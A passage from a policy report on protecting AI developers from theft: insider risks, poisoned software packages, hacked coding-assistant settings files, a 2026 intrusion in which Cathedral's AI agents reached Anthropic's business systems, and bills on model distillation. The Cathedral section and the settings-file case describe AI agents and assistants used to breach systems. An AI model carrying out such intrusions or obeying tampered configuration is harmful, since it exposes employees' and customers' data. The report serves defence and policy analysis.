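Both checks continue after the person starts work. Kim Kwang Jin had been at the Atlanta blockchain company for over a year when he allegedly changed its code. Requiring a second person to approve every change might have stopped him. The reviewer should not be someone the employee recommended for hire, since one member of Kim's team had helped another get hired.

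### Packages and coding assistants

Companies can't inspect every free software package they use, but they can avoid installing new versions automatically. Waiting a few days gives others time to discover a compromise like the one that affected the JavaScript package Axios. Waiting is risky when the new version fixes a serious security flaw, so someone has to be able to override the delay. Machines that build software should hold as few keys as possible, because TeamPCP's program collected keys from such machines.

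A company should also treat a coding assistant's settings file, like the one MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE altered, as program code and have a second person review each change. It should restrict which commands the assistant can run without approval. The review would not have stopped the hackers if they had also controlled the reviewer's account. In the UNC4899 case, managed laptops that block file transfers from personal devices would have helped.

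### The Cathedral intrusion

In 2026 researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. They said their AI agents took less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's October report, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the researchers did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations.

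The two companies disagree about the rest. Anthropic said that Cathedral exaggerated the risk and broke the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it followed research standards. Both have an interest in being believed, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic needs customers to trust it.

If Anthropic's account is right, the intrusion shows why a developer should keep its payroll and customer records apart from the systems that hold its models. A supplier's mistake then exposes only the part of the developer's business that the supplier handles, and an intruder who wants the weights has to break in again. The intrusion is only modest evidence of how well Anthropic would resist a state, because the researchers spent hours on the attack and a spy agency could spend months. The agency could also use the stolen internal messages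 and salaries to help choose an employee to bribe or impersonate, and the customers' contact details to make a false email from Anthropic more convincing.

### What the law can add

The main bill on distillation in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, seems to have stalled. A committee approved it unanimously in April, but The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* later listed it as not having passed either chamber. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it on 15 November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but this bill isn't one of them.

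As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would have the State Department publish a list of companies that extract American models. The Commerce Department and other agencies would then have to vote on adding later offenders to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, and the president could freeze their American assets. AI developers could report attacks to the Commerce Department confidentially.

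That version defines extraction broadly enough to include breaking a provider's rule against training on its answers, even without a false account or stolen key. The Taiwanese news article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports the objection that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that vary and can change often. Critics want the law to require deliberate account fraud as well as systematic extraction, and they want the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each accusation. The law would still cover most of what Anthropic describes if those changes were made. Without them, an AI company could help put a foreign competitor on a government blacklist with evidence that nobody outside sees.

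The bill's direct effects would probably be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would require five full-time staff and $35 million through 2031, and that very few additional people and companies would face penalties.

The Entity List is also a weak tool against distillation. CNAS points out that the Commerce Department doesn't treat API answers as a controlled export, so a listing may not prohibit an American provider from serving the company. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that Zhipu is on the list, yet Anthropic says the company distilled Claude this summer. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, Washington hadn't listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

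CNAS therefore recommends an emergency presidential order banning American companies from selling AI services to named labs and freezing the assets of the resellers that supply them. If the labs carried on, the government would freeze their assets too. Anthropic already refuses to serve customers in China, so the ban would matter more to cloud companies and American resellers, which would face legal penalties if they didn't check who was buying. CNAS also supports the Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the act would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote use of controlled equipment that poses a serious security risk.

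The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two House members introduced in October, is a more modest proposal. It would have NIST, the US standards agency, work with companies to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them. The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026) reports that the bill includes North Korea and China among its countries of concern. Chinese labs have changed their methods several times in less than a year, but NIST would have 180 days just to begin the work, and MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that the bill sets no separate deadline for finishing the standards.

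Companies can also sue without waiting for Congress. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. CNAS cites the case as an example of how hard it is to enforce American law against resellers abroad.
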